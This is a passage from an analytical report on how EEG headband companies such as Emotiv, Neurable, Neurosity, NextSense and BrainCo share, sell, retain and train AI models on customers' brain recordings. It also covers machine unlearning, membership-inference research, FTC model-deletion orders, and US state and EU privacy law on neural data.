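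Neurosity promises in its 2019 policy not to "disclose, trade, rent, sell, or otherwise share" personal information without consent, except where the rest of the policy or the law permits it. The legal exception could allow a lot of sharing in places with few laws on brain data. Neurosity also asks customers to opt in before it shares their de-identified data with outside researchers. But it separately reserves the right to give researchers de-identified data and doesn't mention consent there, so it is unclear what the opt-in adds.

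Emotiv promises on its help page not to sell users' data, but its July 2025 privacy policy doesn't include that promise. The policy allows Emotiv to share aggregated EEG data with third parties for research and to improve its services. Because "aggregated" can include a pool of individual recordings, Emotiv could give another company an AI training set without asking the people whose recordings are in it.

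Neurable says on its website, "We do not sell brain data." This is broader than NextSense's promise, because "brain data" would naturally include recordings without names. But Neurable's August 2024 app policy doesn't repeat the promise, and it lets the company share aggregated or de-identified data with third parties for its lawful business purposes, including promoting the business. The clause doesn't restrict who the third parties are, what they do with the data or whether they pay for it.

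Neurable offers customers an unusually useful way to check on sharing. They can ask for a list of every third party and affiliate that the company has shared their personal information with or sold it to, along with a way to contact the third parties. The list leaves out service providers, and probably anyone who received only de-identified data.

| Company and policy | Promise about selling | Sharing without a separate opt-in | Change of ownership |
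|---|---|---|---|
| Emotiv, July 2025 | None in the policy | Aggregated EEG data, for research and improving services | Personal information may go to the buyer |
| Neurable app, August 2024 | None in the policy | Aggregated or de-identified data, for lawful business purposes | Personal information may go to the buyer |
| Neurosity, September 2019 | No sale without consent, with exceptions | Aggregated or de-identified data, for research programmes | Personal information may go to the buyer |
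| NextSense, September 2025 | Does not sell personal data | Aggregated and anonymized data | No clause |
| Interaxon, revised 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Bradbury describes Interaxon's new sentence on AI training but not its clauses on sharing or acquisition. Bradbury also doesn't name the six companies in the 2026 review that promised not to sell data, so Muse users can't tell from this account whether Interaxon was one of them.

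The companies also place different limits on their service providers. Neurosity doesn't authorize its providers to use personal information for their own purposes, which would stop a cloud host from training its own model on the recordings. NextSense holds its providers to strict confidentiality, which should prevent leaks but might not stop a provider from training on the data internally. Neurable's 2024 policy lists the types of provider it uses, such as hosting and customer support, but doesn't describe any limits on them.

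Emotiv's privacy policy defines "Emotiv" as five companies, based in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Under that definition, if one of them sends recordings to another, even in a different country, Emotiv has not shared them with a third party.

A company may be unable to get brain data back once an outside researcher has a copy. Emotiv warns volunteers that it can't delete their experiment data once a third party has it. Neurosity tells customers who withdraw from its research programme that it won't share their data in new studies, which implies that existing studies may keep it.

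### The FocusCalm headband

BrainCo, which makes the FocusCalm headband, started in Massachusetts in 2015 and is now headquartered in Hangzhou, China. It states in its FocusCalm policy that recordings stay on the customer's device. Hunterbrook published the most detailed challenge to that statement, an investigation titled *BrainCo*, in September 2025 with the podcast *Pablo Torre Finds Out*. The reporters alleged that BrainCo had probably collected brain data from schoolchildren and elite athletes, and that Chinese authorities could demand any data that reached its offices in China. They also traced investments in BrainCo to Chinese government funds and to a state-owned electronics company under US sanctions.

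The reporters' main evidence about the data was:

- Riccardo Ceccarelli, an Italian sports doctor who trains athletes with FocusCalm, said that every session is uploaded to the cloud.
- BrainCo's general privacy policy for its devices lists raw EEG among the data it collects. Personal data from devices in the United States stays on US servers, but BrainCo may share aggregated information with its offices abroad and with third parties.
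- In an interview published in 2019, BrainCo's founder, Bicheng Han, said the company had EEG data from over 50,000 people and had used data from its devices to train 90% of its models.
- A US patent application from 2020 describes information passing directly between a headband and cloud servers.
- A BrainCo document for software developers describes the device sending them brainwave data every half second.

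A BrainCo spokesperson denied that the company collects any customer's EEG data, saying that the data stays on the user's device and that the app deletes it after each use. The company also denied working with the Chinese military and accused Hunterbrook of "unsubstantiated speculation". Three days later, BrainCo revised the FocusCalm policy. In the new version, it states that only computed scores go to its servers and that nobody can reconstruct the recordings from them.

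The general policy is the best evidence here because BrainCo itself claims the right to collect raw EEG in it. But it conflicts with the FocusCalm policy, and a customer can't tell which one describes the product. Ceccarelli has used the system, but BrainCo helped integrate its headbands into his training equipment, so his sessions may not work like an ordinary customer's.

The other evidence is weaker. A patent application describes a possible design, which may differ from the product on sale. A headband can send data to a developer's app every half second without the data leaving the phone. Han may have been boasting, since he also claimed access to a Harvard EEG database that Harvard told Hunterbrook it didn't recognise. A former BrainCo executive told the reporters that the company wasn't collecting much data.

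Hunterbrook doesn't document any transfer of an American customer's recordings to China. The reporters infer the risk of such a transfer from BrainCo's location, its conflicting policies, and Chinese laws that require companies to hand over data on national security grounds. Hunterbrook's investment affiliate declared no position related to the article at publication.

Two days later, three Republicans who chair the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2025) or its subcommittees asked the US Justice Department to investigate BrainCo. Their letter cites Hunterbrook for the central allegations, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It adds that, according to BrainCo's general privacy policy, the company collects personal information from people under 18.

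Even if BrainCo's answer is accurate, the company still receives brain data in the form of scores. The 2019 interview also included a claim that EEG data could not cross borders but "models trained with this data can". The claim disappeared from the online article around the time Hunterbrook questioned the company. A company could indeed keep all its recordings in the country where they were made and still export a model trained on them.

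### What happens when another company buys the business

More than two-thirds of the companies in the 2026 review allow brain data to pass to a new owner if the company is sold. Under such a policy, an insurer that bought a headband company could acquire three years of a customer's sleep recordings.

The insurer might see some customer data before it has bought anything. Neurable and Neurosity both allow disclosures for deals that are only proposed, and Neurable mentions sharing information with prospective counterparties and their advisers. A bidder that later dropped out could have already seen personal information. Neither clause limits disclosures to contracts and customer numbers, though bidders usually have more use for those than for anyone's overnight EEG.

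If the insurer buys the headband company's shares, the company still exists and its promises to customers continue, although the insurer now controls it. If the insurer buys only assets, such as the recordings and the software, whether it also takes on those promises depends much more on the contract and the law.

NextSense's policy has no acquisition clause, and how much this protects customers depends on how the company is sold. Read strictly, the policy would require NextSense to get customers to opt in before it gave identifiable recordings to a company buying its assets, because an asset sale isn't among the listed exceptions. A share purchase wouldn't require an opt-in, since NextSense would keep the recordings and only its owner would change.

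Of these four companies, only Emotiv addressed what a buyer may do. Its July 2025 policy let a buyer use personal information only as the policy allowed. This restriction covers names and email addresses, but Emotiv defined EEG data as non-personal, so it doesn't clearly cover recordings. A customer could argue that it does if the buyer also receives the accounts that identify whose recordings they are. Even then, the policy let Emotiv revise its terms at any time and treat continued use as agreement. If a buyer inherited that power, it could replace the policy soon after the acquisition.

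Neurable's 2026 terms could better protect users from a buyer's new plans for their data, because changes to those terms cannot expand the use of neural data without separate consent. But this would help only if the buyer took over the terms, and it might not cover recordings that Neurable had already de-identified.

None of the four companies clearly promises to tell customers if it is sold. Emotiv wrote that customers "may be notified" by email or a prominent notice. Neurable and Neurosity don't mention notice in their acquisition clauses. NextSense promises to announce material changes to its policy before they take effect, but a new owner might not change the policy at first, in which case this promise wouldn't require an announcement.

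The acquisition clauses don't give customers a right to stop the transfer either. Emotiv referred to "any choices you may have" without saying what they were. It also listed completing corporate transactions as a legitimate interest for which it could process personal information without consent. Neurosity customers can object to some uses of their information on grounds specific to their situation, where the law gives them that right. Otherwise, a customer who hears about the deal in time can close the account, though that may not remove the recordings.

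If the buyer breaks a promise, regulators may be able to act. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which can include sharing neural data, according to Antonopoulos in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (2026). The risk of enforcement could deter a buyer, but an investigation might begin only after the buyer had used the recordings.

The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe shows how much customers' privacy can depend on who buys their data. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2025 with the genetic data of about 15 million customers, and its privacy statement allowed it to transfer their information in a bankruptcy. More than two dozen states went to court in June, arguing that it needed customers' express consent to sell their data. The bankruptcy judge still approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research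 Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, which had outbid the drug company Regeneron. TTAM agreed to honour the existing privacy policies and to keep letting customers delete their data. 23andMe's customers benefited from months of news coverage and the attention of state attorneys general, which a failed EEG headband company with a few thousand users might never attract.

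## Deleting data after a model has been trained on it

TTAM promised to keep letting 23andMe's customers delete their data, but deleting a file does not change a model that a company has already trained on it. Suppose a customer who has worn an EEG headband for a year asks the company to delete everything. By then, the customer's data may be in five places:

- The account, with the name, email address and settings.
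- The stored recordings and the scores computed from them.
- Backups of both.
- De-identified copies, such as a training set.
- The trained model, whose internal values the recordings helped to set.

### What the companies promise to delete

Emotiv, Neurable, Neurosity and NextSense all let customers ask for their personal information to be deleted. NextSense promises to respond within two weeks, and Emotiv tries to respond within 30 days. NextSense allows for "certain exceptions" to deletion without listing them. Neurable calls the right "not absolute" but lets customers appeal. Emotiv may reject a request that is "extremely impractical", and it could easily say that about retraining a model to remove a customer's data.

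Emotiv's July 2025 policy did not count EEG data as personal information, so these promises didn't cover the recordings. When a customer deleted an account, Emotiv removed the personal details and destroyed the link between the customer and the OwnerID attached to their recordings. It could then keep the recordings for research and to improve its services. The customer permanently lost access to them, so deleting the account could leave Emotiv with the only copy.

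Emotiv also wrote that it generally keeps protected health information for at least six years, which is hard to reconcile with removing all of a customer's personal information when the account is deleted.

Elemind, which makes a sleep headband, describes a similar arrangement much more plainly. According to its *Account Deletion* page, the company keeps the raw EEG after a customer deletes their account, along with the date and time of each recording, the time zone, and the customer's gender, weight and height. The company says nobody can link this data back to the customer, but those details could considerably narrow down who the customer is.

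| Company and policy | De-identified recordings after deletion | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| Emotiv, July 2025 | May keep them for research and improving services | Some information may remain, with no time limit |
| Neurable app, August 2024 | Not clear | Not mentioned |
| Neurosity, September 2019 | May continue to use them | Removed from the cloud; data may persist in a database for up to 30 days |
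| NextSense, September 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Interaxon, revised 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

Neurable's policy lets the company de-identify data it no longer needs instead of deleting it, but Neurable doesn't say whether it may do the same when a customer asks for deletion. Neurosity gives the most specific time limit for leftover copies, but it can wait up to ten years before deleting the personal information in an inactive account. Bradbury advises readers to ask about deletion.

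None of the four policies mentions removing a recording's influence from a trained model. Emotiv comes closest, warning that it won't reverse any use of personal information from before a customer withdrew consent. Neurosity acknowledges the problem in a guide to brain data privacy, under the heading "You Can't Revoke What's Already Been Learned", but its 2019 policy doesn't address it.

A company can remove a customer's recordings from a training set only if it can identify them. Once Emotiv destroyed the link to an OwnerID, it could no longer look up that customer's recordings by name. Closing the account could therefore make it impossible to remove the recordings later.

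### Why the influence remains

Some calculations are easy to undo. If a company has computed the average sleep time $m$ of $n$ customers, it can exactly remove a customer who slept for $x$ hours by changing the average to $(nm-x)/(n-1)$. This requires knowing $x$, so the company has to correct the average before it deletes the record.

A brain foundation model learns by predicting hidden parts of recordings and adjusting its internal values to reduce the error. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

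$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(x_t;\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's internal values at step $t$, $x_t$ is the recording used at that step, $L$ is the prediction error, $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Deleting the recording $x_t$ doesn't change $\theta$. Subtracting the adjustment made at step $t$ wouldn't remove the recording's influence either, because that adjustment changed the values from which every later adjustment started.

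A trained model can be too small to hold a copy of every recording. For example, a model with 100 million internal values, trained on the roughly 184 billion readings in 50,000 hours of four-channel EEG, would have one value for every 1,840 readings, too few to store them all. It might still memorize a few unusual or frequently repeated stretches.

### What someone could recover from a model

Language and image models have regenerated training examples after repeated prompting, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). The evidence that EEG models can do this is much weaker. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) audited the EEG models BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT but did not demonstrate that anyone could reconstruct a waveform.

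Membership inference is a more limited attack that aims to determine only whether a person's data was in the training set, which can itself be sensitive. Tai's membership test scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it tested only the small classifier attached to each model, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could identify the people whose recordings were used in pretraining.

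The best evidence on pretraining comes from heart recordings. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of model on each of five public datasets. In one attack, the attacker had recordings of the target and could see the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces to summarize a recording. The attacker averaged each person's embeddings and checked how close they were to those of known participants. The researchers set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of non-participants. The table shows the share of participants the attack found in a small dataset and in the one with the most recordings.

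| Model | Small dataset (BUTQDB) | Largest dataset (SHAREE) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 100% | 26% |
| TS2Vec | 100% | 28% |
| Masked model, convolutional | 57% | 15% |
| Masked model, transformer | 29% | 6% |

The bottom two models, which learn by filling in hidden stretches of signal as REVE does, leaked less in this test. The results for the small dataset are unreliable because rates such as 57% and 29% suggest that the test included only about seven participants and similarly few non-participants, too few to measure a 1% false alarm rate.

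The non-participants also came from other datasets, so the attack may have relied partly on differences in equipment or hospital. The results could therefore overstate how well it distinguishes individuals. Such differences wouldn't help an attacker tell two Muse users apart, because both wear the same kind of headband.

Even if the 6% rate held for a headband company, a positive result would not reliably show that a customer's data had been used in training. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 customers were in the training set. The attack would correctly flag about six of them and wrongly flag about 99 of the others. A customer who used the same test to check whether the company had honored a deletion request would have the same problem.

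Embeddings pose a more immediate risk if the company stores them. Tai trained software to recover features of the signal, such as the strength of its rhythms, from the embeddings of people whose data was not used in the training. The software did better than chance in all eight settings, which included two-channel sleep recordings. Some of the effects were small, and the result is not very surprising because an embedding is useful only if it preserves features like these. But a company could delete a raw recording and still keep a good deal of information about it. A thorough deletion would cover embeddings and scores as well as the recording.

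### Retraining and unlearning

The surest way to remove recordings' influence from a model is to delete them from the training set and train a new model from scratch. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for one processor, repeating REVE's 260 hours of training would cost $520. Interaxon's model may be larger, but a company could limit the cost by collecting deletion requests and retraining once every few months. Bradbury's claim that removing the data's influence is "extremely difficult" therefore seems too strong for EEG models of the size described here, as does the stronger claim by Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute, that existing privacy frameworks are "fundamentally incompatible" with how foundation models are built.

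Other costs could easily exceed the computing bill. A sleep classifier built on the old model would need retraining to work with the new one, and the company would have to test both again. It would also have to replace any copies held by licensees or installed on customers' phones. Before retraining, it would still need to identify which recordings to leave out.

A company can prepare for deletion requests by dividing its customers into, say, 20 groups, training a separate model on each group's data, and combining the models' predictions. If a customer asks for their data to be deleted, the company retrains only the model for that customer's group, which takes about 5% of the computation needed to retrain all 20. All of a customer's nightly recordings have to be in the same group, or one request could require retraining every model.

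The savings shrink as requests accumulate. With $k$ equal groups and $r$ requests from customers spread randomly among them, the expected share of models to retrain is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^r.$$

If the data is split into 20 groups, with a separate model trained on each, 20 deletion requests would affect about 64% of the models, and 60 requests about 95%. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021), which proposed this approach, reported retraining 4.63 times as fast on a dataset of purchases but only 1.36 times as fast on a large image-recognition task. The method is also poorly suited to foundation models, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data and their embeddings are harder to combine than simple predictions.

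Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead. One approach estimates how the internal values would have differed without a recording $z$:

$$\theta_{-z}\approx\theta+\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $H$ is a table describing how the slope of the average error changes as the internal values change. For a model with 100 million values, the table would have $10^{16}$ entries, so developers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that removing the recording changes little, which may not hold for a large neural network.

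*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) requires a good method to remove the deleted data's influence completely, take less time than retraining, and produce a model nearly as useful as a retrained one. The first requirement is the hardest to verify. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) studies a case close to a customer's deletion request, in which all of one or more people's data is removed from a model that recognizes how engaged someone is. It judges the updated model against one retrained without those people's data. That makes sense in research, but a company that had retrained its model could simply use the retrained one.

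The engagement study is also about removing unreliable training data, which is easier than protecting privacy because a model can perform as well as a retrained one and still contain traces of the people whose data was removed. In Tai's audit, models that did well on one privacy test still leaked information on another. Neither unlearning study tested a brain foundation model, so headband companies have little basis yet for promising that they can remove a customer's influence from one.

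### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete models or algorithms as well as data:

- **Cambridge Analytica, December 2019:** algorithms derived from Facebook users' data that the firm had obtained deceptively.
- **Everalbum, January 2021:** facial recognition models trained on photos and videos from its storage app.
- **WW International and Kurbo, March 2022:** algorithms built with data collected from children without parental consent.
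- **Ring, May 2023:** models derived from customers' home videos that the company had unlawfully reviewed.
- **Rite Aid, December 2023:** algorithms developed with images from its stores' facial recognition system.

None of these cases concerned brain data. The Chilean court's order against Emotiv covered Guido Girardi's stored data.

Everalbum is the closest parallel to a headband company. The FTC alleged that it misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models, along with the face embeddings of users who had not given express consent. A similar order against a headband company could cover its recordings, its models and the embeddings computed from customers' EEG.

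Destroying a model removes the need to find one person's influence in it. But most of these cases ended in settlements, which don't establish that every company must destroy a model after using data improperly. A customer also can't get an order to destroy a model just by sending a deletion request.

### What withdrawing consent can achieve

Withdrawing consent is most effective before a company assembles its training set, when the company can leave the recordings out. After training, it can still exclude the recordings from the next model if it can identify them, but it can't undo research it has already published.

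Companies can stop using recordings they already have, but their policies don't always promise this. Emotiv's July 2025 policy let the company keep using de-identified EEG data after a customer withdrew consent, including to improve its services. Its later opt-in for AI training may have changed this. Neurable lets customers withdraw consent to the collection or sharing of their personal information, but its 2024 policy doesn't explain what happens to recordings it has already de-identified. NextSense customers can stop taking part in data collection, but it's less clear whether this also covers recordings from past nights.

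Removing one customer's influence from a model would also barely change what it can do. If a customer contributed 100 hours of a 50,000-hour training set, or 0.2%, a model retrained without those hours would probably work just as well on other people's EEG. Deleting the stored recordings usually matters more to the customer because, as Neurosity's guide points out, a company that keeps them can analyse them again with better AI.

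## What the law requires companies to tell users

A company that keeps a customer's old recordings can train another model on them years later. Whether it has to tell the customer depends largely on where the customer lives. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the requirement varies by state and often depends on the company's size or on a disputed definition. The European Union has a single law with stricter rules on what companies must tell users and on new uses of old data.

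### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and businesses that handle patient data for them. Whether it protects an EEG recording therefore depends on who holds it. HIPAA protects a recording made by a sleep clinic, but not one that the same patient uploads to the manufacturer of a headband bought online, because, as DWT explains, no insurer or healthcare provider is involved.

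Emotiv's July 2025 policy used the HIPAA term "protected health information", but a company doesn't come under HIPAA by borrowing its vocabulary.

Some other health laws apply to consumer devices. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health data outside the medical system and lets individuals sue. The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule covers apps that track sleep or mental health. It requires companies to tell users about a breach, which can include sharing their data without permission, but training a model in-house isn't clearly a breach.

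### State laws on neural data

Five states had passed neural data laws by mid-2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Delaware's legislature had passed a bill that the governor had not yet signed. California has since also regulated neural data in workplace surveillance, as Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* notes, but that doesn't affect people who buy a headband for themselves.

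| State, date in force | Nervous system activity covered | Consent | Companies covered | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Central and peripheral, perhaps only if used for identification | Opt-in | Disputed for small companies | Attorney general, district attorneys |
| California, January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Right to limit some uses | Mostly larger businesses | Privacy agency, attorney general |
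| Montana, October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Opt-in, with separate consent for secondary uses | Disputed for companies that don't handle genetic data | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Central | Opt-in | Almost any company that processes sensitive data | Attorney general |
| Vermont, January 2028 | Central | Opt-in | Those with sensitive data on 3,000 residents, among others | Attorney general |

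EEG measures activity in the brain, which is part of the central nervous system, so all five definitions can include EEG data. Whether a definition also covers the peripheral nervous system matters more for products such as wristbands that read muscle signals.

None of the five definitions mentions scores computed from EEG. California's covers information generated by measuring nervous system activity, except information "inferred from nonneural information". A sleep stage computed from EEG is inferred from neural information, so the exception doesn't apply. The exception does exclude a sleep stage that a ring computes from heartbeat and movement, even if it reveals the same thing about the sleeper. *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024) explains that the legislature added the exception because all human behavior ultimately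 results from nervous system activity, so without a limit "neural data" could cover almost anything. Montana's definition similarly leaves out downstream physical effects such as breathing rate.

Colorado's *House Bill 24-1058* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) may not cover an ordinary sleep headband, because it treats neural data as a kind of "biological data" and covers biological data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. Mathews and Nadel (2025), in *The Human Brain*, report that most commentators think the act doesn't cover neural data used for other purposes. (Nadel is a lawyer at Meta, which makes a wristband that reads muscle signals.) There is a decent argument for broader coverage, because in their opening declaration the legislators list biological data and neural data as two separate additions to the state's sensitive data, and find that neural data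 always contains information that may link it to a person. But the operative section adds only biological data, and courts usually give operative text more weight than a declaration.

It is unclear which companies Montana's law covers. Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) added "neurotechnology data" to a genetic privacy law without changing that law's definition of an "entity", which must either sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. Read literally, the law does not apply to a headband company that does neither. Mathews and Nadel think the legislative history supports covering such companies. If they are right, Montana's law could be the strictest of the five on AI training, because a company needs separate express consent to use the data beyond the product's primary purpose. The law's research exemption for de-identified data also mentions only genetic data, so de-identified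 brain recordings might not be exempt.

### Which companies the state laws reach

Connecticut's law has the widest reach. It applies to any company that processes consumers' sensitive data, except companies that do so only to complete a payment, according to Byte Back's *Connecticut Enacts Significant Amendments to State's Data Privacy Law* (2025). A startup with a few dozen customers in Connecticut would have to comply.

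Vermont's threshold is probably higher than it looks. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) warns startups that they could come under the law with neural data from as few as 3,000 consumers, whatever their revenue. Those consumers must live in Vermont, which has only about 650,000 people. If all 200,000 users Muse reported in 2024 lived in the United States and were spread evenly across it, fewer than 400 would live in Vermont. At that rate, a company would need about 1.6 million US users to reach 3,000 Vermonters. The law may therefore not cover most of today's headband companies, unless they hold other sensitive data on many more residents.

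California's law applies mainly to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26 million and to those that trade personal information on a large scale.

Customers can't sue under any of the five laws merely because a company trained AI on their recordings. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) found that most of the neural data bills introduced in 2026 also relied on attorneys general for enforcement, though two Illinois bills would have let individuals sue.

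### What the state laws require companies to disclose about training

Connecticut requires companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. BCLP's *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law* describes this requirement as broadly applicable and little noticed. Vermont's law contains a similar one, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update*.

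However, a brain foundation model trained on EEG isn't a language model. A company that trained one on its customers' sleep recordings could probably answer "no" truthfully, and a customer reading that answer might conclude that the company didn't train any AI on their data. The company would still have to list its purposes for using personal data, but people disagree about whether "improving our services" discloses training.

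Even after a customer consents, Connecticut and Vermont also let a company process neural data only as reasonably necessary for the purposes for which it collected the data. Cooley sees a credible argument that training a model to make a focus app more accurate meets this test, but notes that Vermont's act doesn't address the question. It would be harder for a company to argue that licensing and outside AI training are necessary because it listed them as purposes from the start, since any company could then avoid the limit by listing more purposes.

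Vermont passed a second law in 2026, H.814, which recognizes rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought. DWT says it creates privacy standards for neural data, but Cooley reports that legislators removed all the binding standards before passing it. Both firms say nobody can enforce it. Its practical effect is a study due in January 2027.

California lets companies collect neural data without opt-in consent, but customers can tell a company to limit its use of the data to what an average consumer would expect. The company has 15 business days to comply. Under regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), however, this right doesn't prevent a company from using the data to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" its own service or device. Even if a customer files a request because they object to training, the company could still use their recordings to retrain its sleep-stage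 classifier.

### The FTC and late policy changes

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

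DWT points out that Section 5 doesn't require companies to publish a privacy policy or to give customers access to their data. A company that writes nothing about its recordings has made no promise that the FTC can enforce, so federal law can be harder to apply to the companies that disclose least. Antonopoulos adds that the FTC has to apply its tests case by case and can't regulate medical devices directly.

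In guidance published in February 2024, the FTC warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and discloses this only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The FTC had challenged retroactive policy changes before. In 2004, it alleged that Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and revised its policy to allow this. In 2023, it similarly alleged that the genetic testing company Vitagene had expanded the list of businesses that could receive data it had already collected. Both companies settled, so neither case produced a court ruling on whether such changes are illegal.

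These cases fit best when a company has broken an earlier promise. Interaxon's old policy didn't explicitly mention training on Muse recordings, and the published accounts don't report that it ruled this out. The FTC would probably have to argue that the omission misled customers, or that the training injured them in a way they couldn't avoid. Injury is harder to show than deception, because the customers still got their sleep reports and the company had removed their names, but customers can't avoid a use that nobody has told them about. If the FTC won, it could seek destruction of the model, as it has in cases about other kinds of data.

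In April 2025, the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey asked the FTC to investigate how neurotechnology companies handle neural data. DWT's 2026 review of federal law mentions no resulting investigation. The senators then introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. It would give the FTC $10 million and a year to study whether existing law is adequate, with annual reports afterwards, but companies would have no immediate new duty to tell customers anything. Mathews and Nadel note that the bill also covers other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movement and heart rate variability. The bill had not advanced when DWT wrote, and it will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

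### Purpose and notice under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to any company that offers products to people in the EU, even one based in Canada or the United States. A company that collects personal data must tell people the specific purposes it will use the data for, its legal basis for each purpose, who will receive the data and how long the company will keep it.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, the company can't later use the data in a way that is incompatible with the purposes it collected the data for. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, it has to consider how closely that purpose is linked to the original ones, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. The company must tell people about a compatible new purpose before using the data for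 it, and generally needs their consent for an incompatible one.

Stricter rules apply to health data, which includes any personal data that reveals something about a person's physical or mental health. A company that processes health data needs explicit consent or one of a few other exceptions, such as the one for scientific research. The EU's Court of Justice reads the definition broadly, and in October 2024 it held in a German case about an online pharmacy that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed. A year of sleep recordings that shows someone waking six times a night seems at least as revealing. It is less clear whether a focus score from a headset game is health data.

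EEG counts as biometric data under these stricter rules only if the company uses it to uniquely identify someone. Few headband companies use it this way, so the health category matters far more to their customers.

The GDPR doesn't mention neural data. Kiesow Cortez (2025), in *Neurotechnology and Privacy*, reports that the GDPR's broad definitions and strong enforcement tools already cover such data more effectively than the law in many other regions, though scholars still debate how well the regulation suits consumer neurotechnology, which it predates.

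### A company that trains first and tells users later

Suppose a company sells a sleep headband and, in its 2025 privacy policy, promises users sleep reports and says it uses their data to "improve our services". In March 2026, it removes names and email addresses from 50,000 hours of recordings and uses the recordings to train a general brain foundation model, which it hopes to license. In November, it adds a sentence about AI training to its policy.

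In all four places below, the company would first argue that the recordings were no longer personal data. If it had met the legal test for de-identified or anonymous data, most of the rules on consent and purpose would not apply to the training. The rest of this section covers the case where a code still links each recording to an account, as at Emotiv in July 2025.

If Colorado's act covers sleep recordings, the company needed the customer's specific, affirmative consent before March, and posting a sentence in November doesn't meet that requirement. The act applies to any processing after August 7, 2024, even of recordings made earlier. A customer who withdraws consent can require the company to delete or de-identify the data, according to Mathews and Nadel.

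The company could reply that it never used the recordings for identification. It could also claim to be too small, since the Colorado Privacy Act usually applies to companies with data on at least 100,000 residents. Mathews and Nadel argue that the state's rules on biometric data cover biological data and bind companies of any size, but this is uncertain because the 2024 act lists biometric and biological data separately. The company could also rely on an exception for improving a service the customer requested. That defense would be reasonable if it used the recordings to improve its sleep-stage classifier, but weak if it used them to train a model it intends to license.

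Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, a company's purpose for using personal information is assessed against what customers could reasonably expect when the company collected it. The regulations include fixing errors in a service the customer requested as an example of a strong link to the original purpose, and using cloud storage customers' information to develop an unrelated facial recognition service as an example of a weak one. Training a general AI model on users' EEG data looks more like the facial recognition example, especially once the company offers the model to others.

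If the purpose fails the expectations test, the company needed consent, and a new notice is not a substitute. Neither silence nor accepting broad terms of use counts as consent. The company's lawyers would cite the rule that lets it use sensitive data to improve its own device, and argue that a general model will eventually produce better sleep reports. The customer's lawyers could reply that this rule only limits customers' right to restrict the use of sensitive data, and that the expectations test still applies. A customer can ask for deletion, but the regulations let the company comply by de-identifying the recordings instead of erasing them.

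Texas's general privacy law, in force since July 2024, has no category for neural data. Its definition of sensitive data includes health diagnoses and biometric data used to identify people, but a recording made for a sleep report is probably neither. A company still needs consent to use data for a purpose incompatible with those it disclosed. However, the law exempts most small businesses under federal size standards, which can include a manufacturer with several hundred employees. Covered companies have 30 days to correct a violation, and customers can't sue under it, according to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws*. Texans therefore depend mainly on the FTC or on the state's older law against deceptive trade practices, which would require a misleading statement or omission that harmed them.

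The customer is in the strongest position in Germany. The company had to tell customers about a new purpose before March, so the November sentence came too late even if the new purpose was compatible with the original one. If the recordings are health data, the company also needed explicit consent or another exception. The customer can complain to a data protection authority, which can order the company to stop and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The customer can also sue for compensation, but has to prove actual harm.

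The main legal dispute in Germany would be over the exception for scientific research. German law allows some research on health data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the individual's. The GDPR's preamble calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes privately funded work and technological development, so a company could claim that training a foundation model qualifies. That claim would be weak for a model built mainly for licensing, and the exception wouldn't excuse the late notice even if it applied.

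In urgent proceedings in May 2025, a German appeals court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts without their consent. The court provisionally accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. In Meta's favor, it had announced its plan in advance and let users object, and the posts were already public. None of this would be true of a headband company that trained on private recordings of people asleep and told them eight months later.

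### International recommendations

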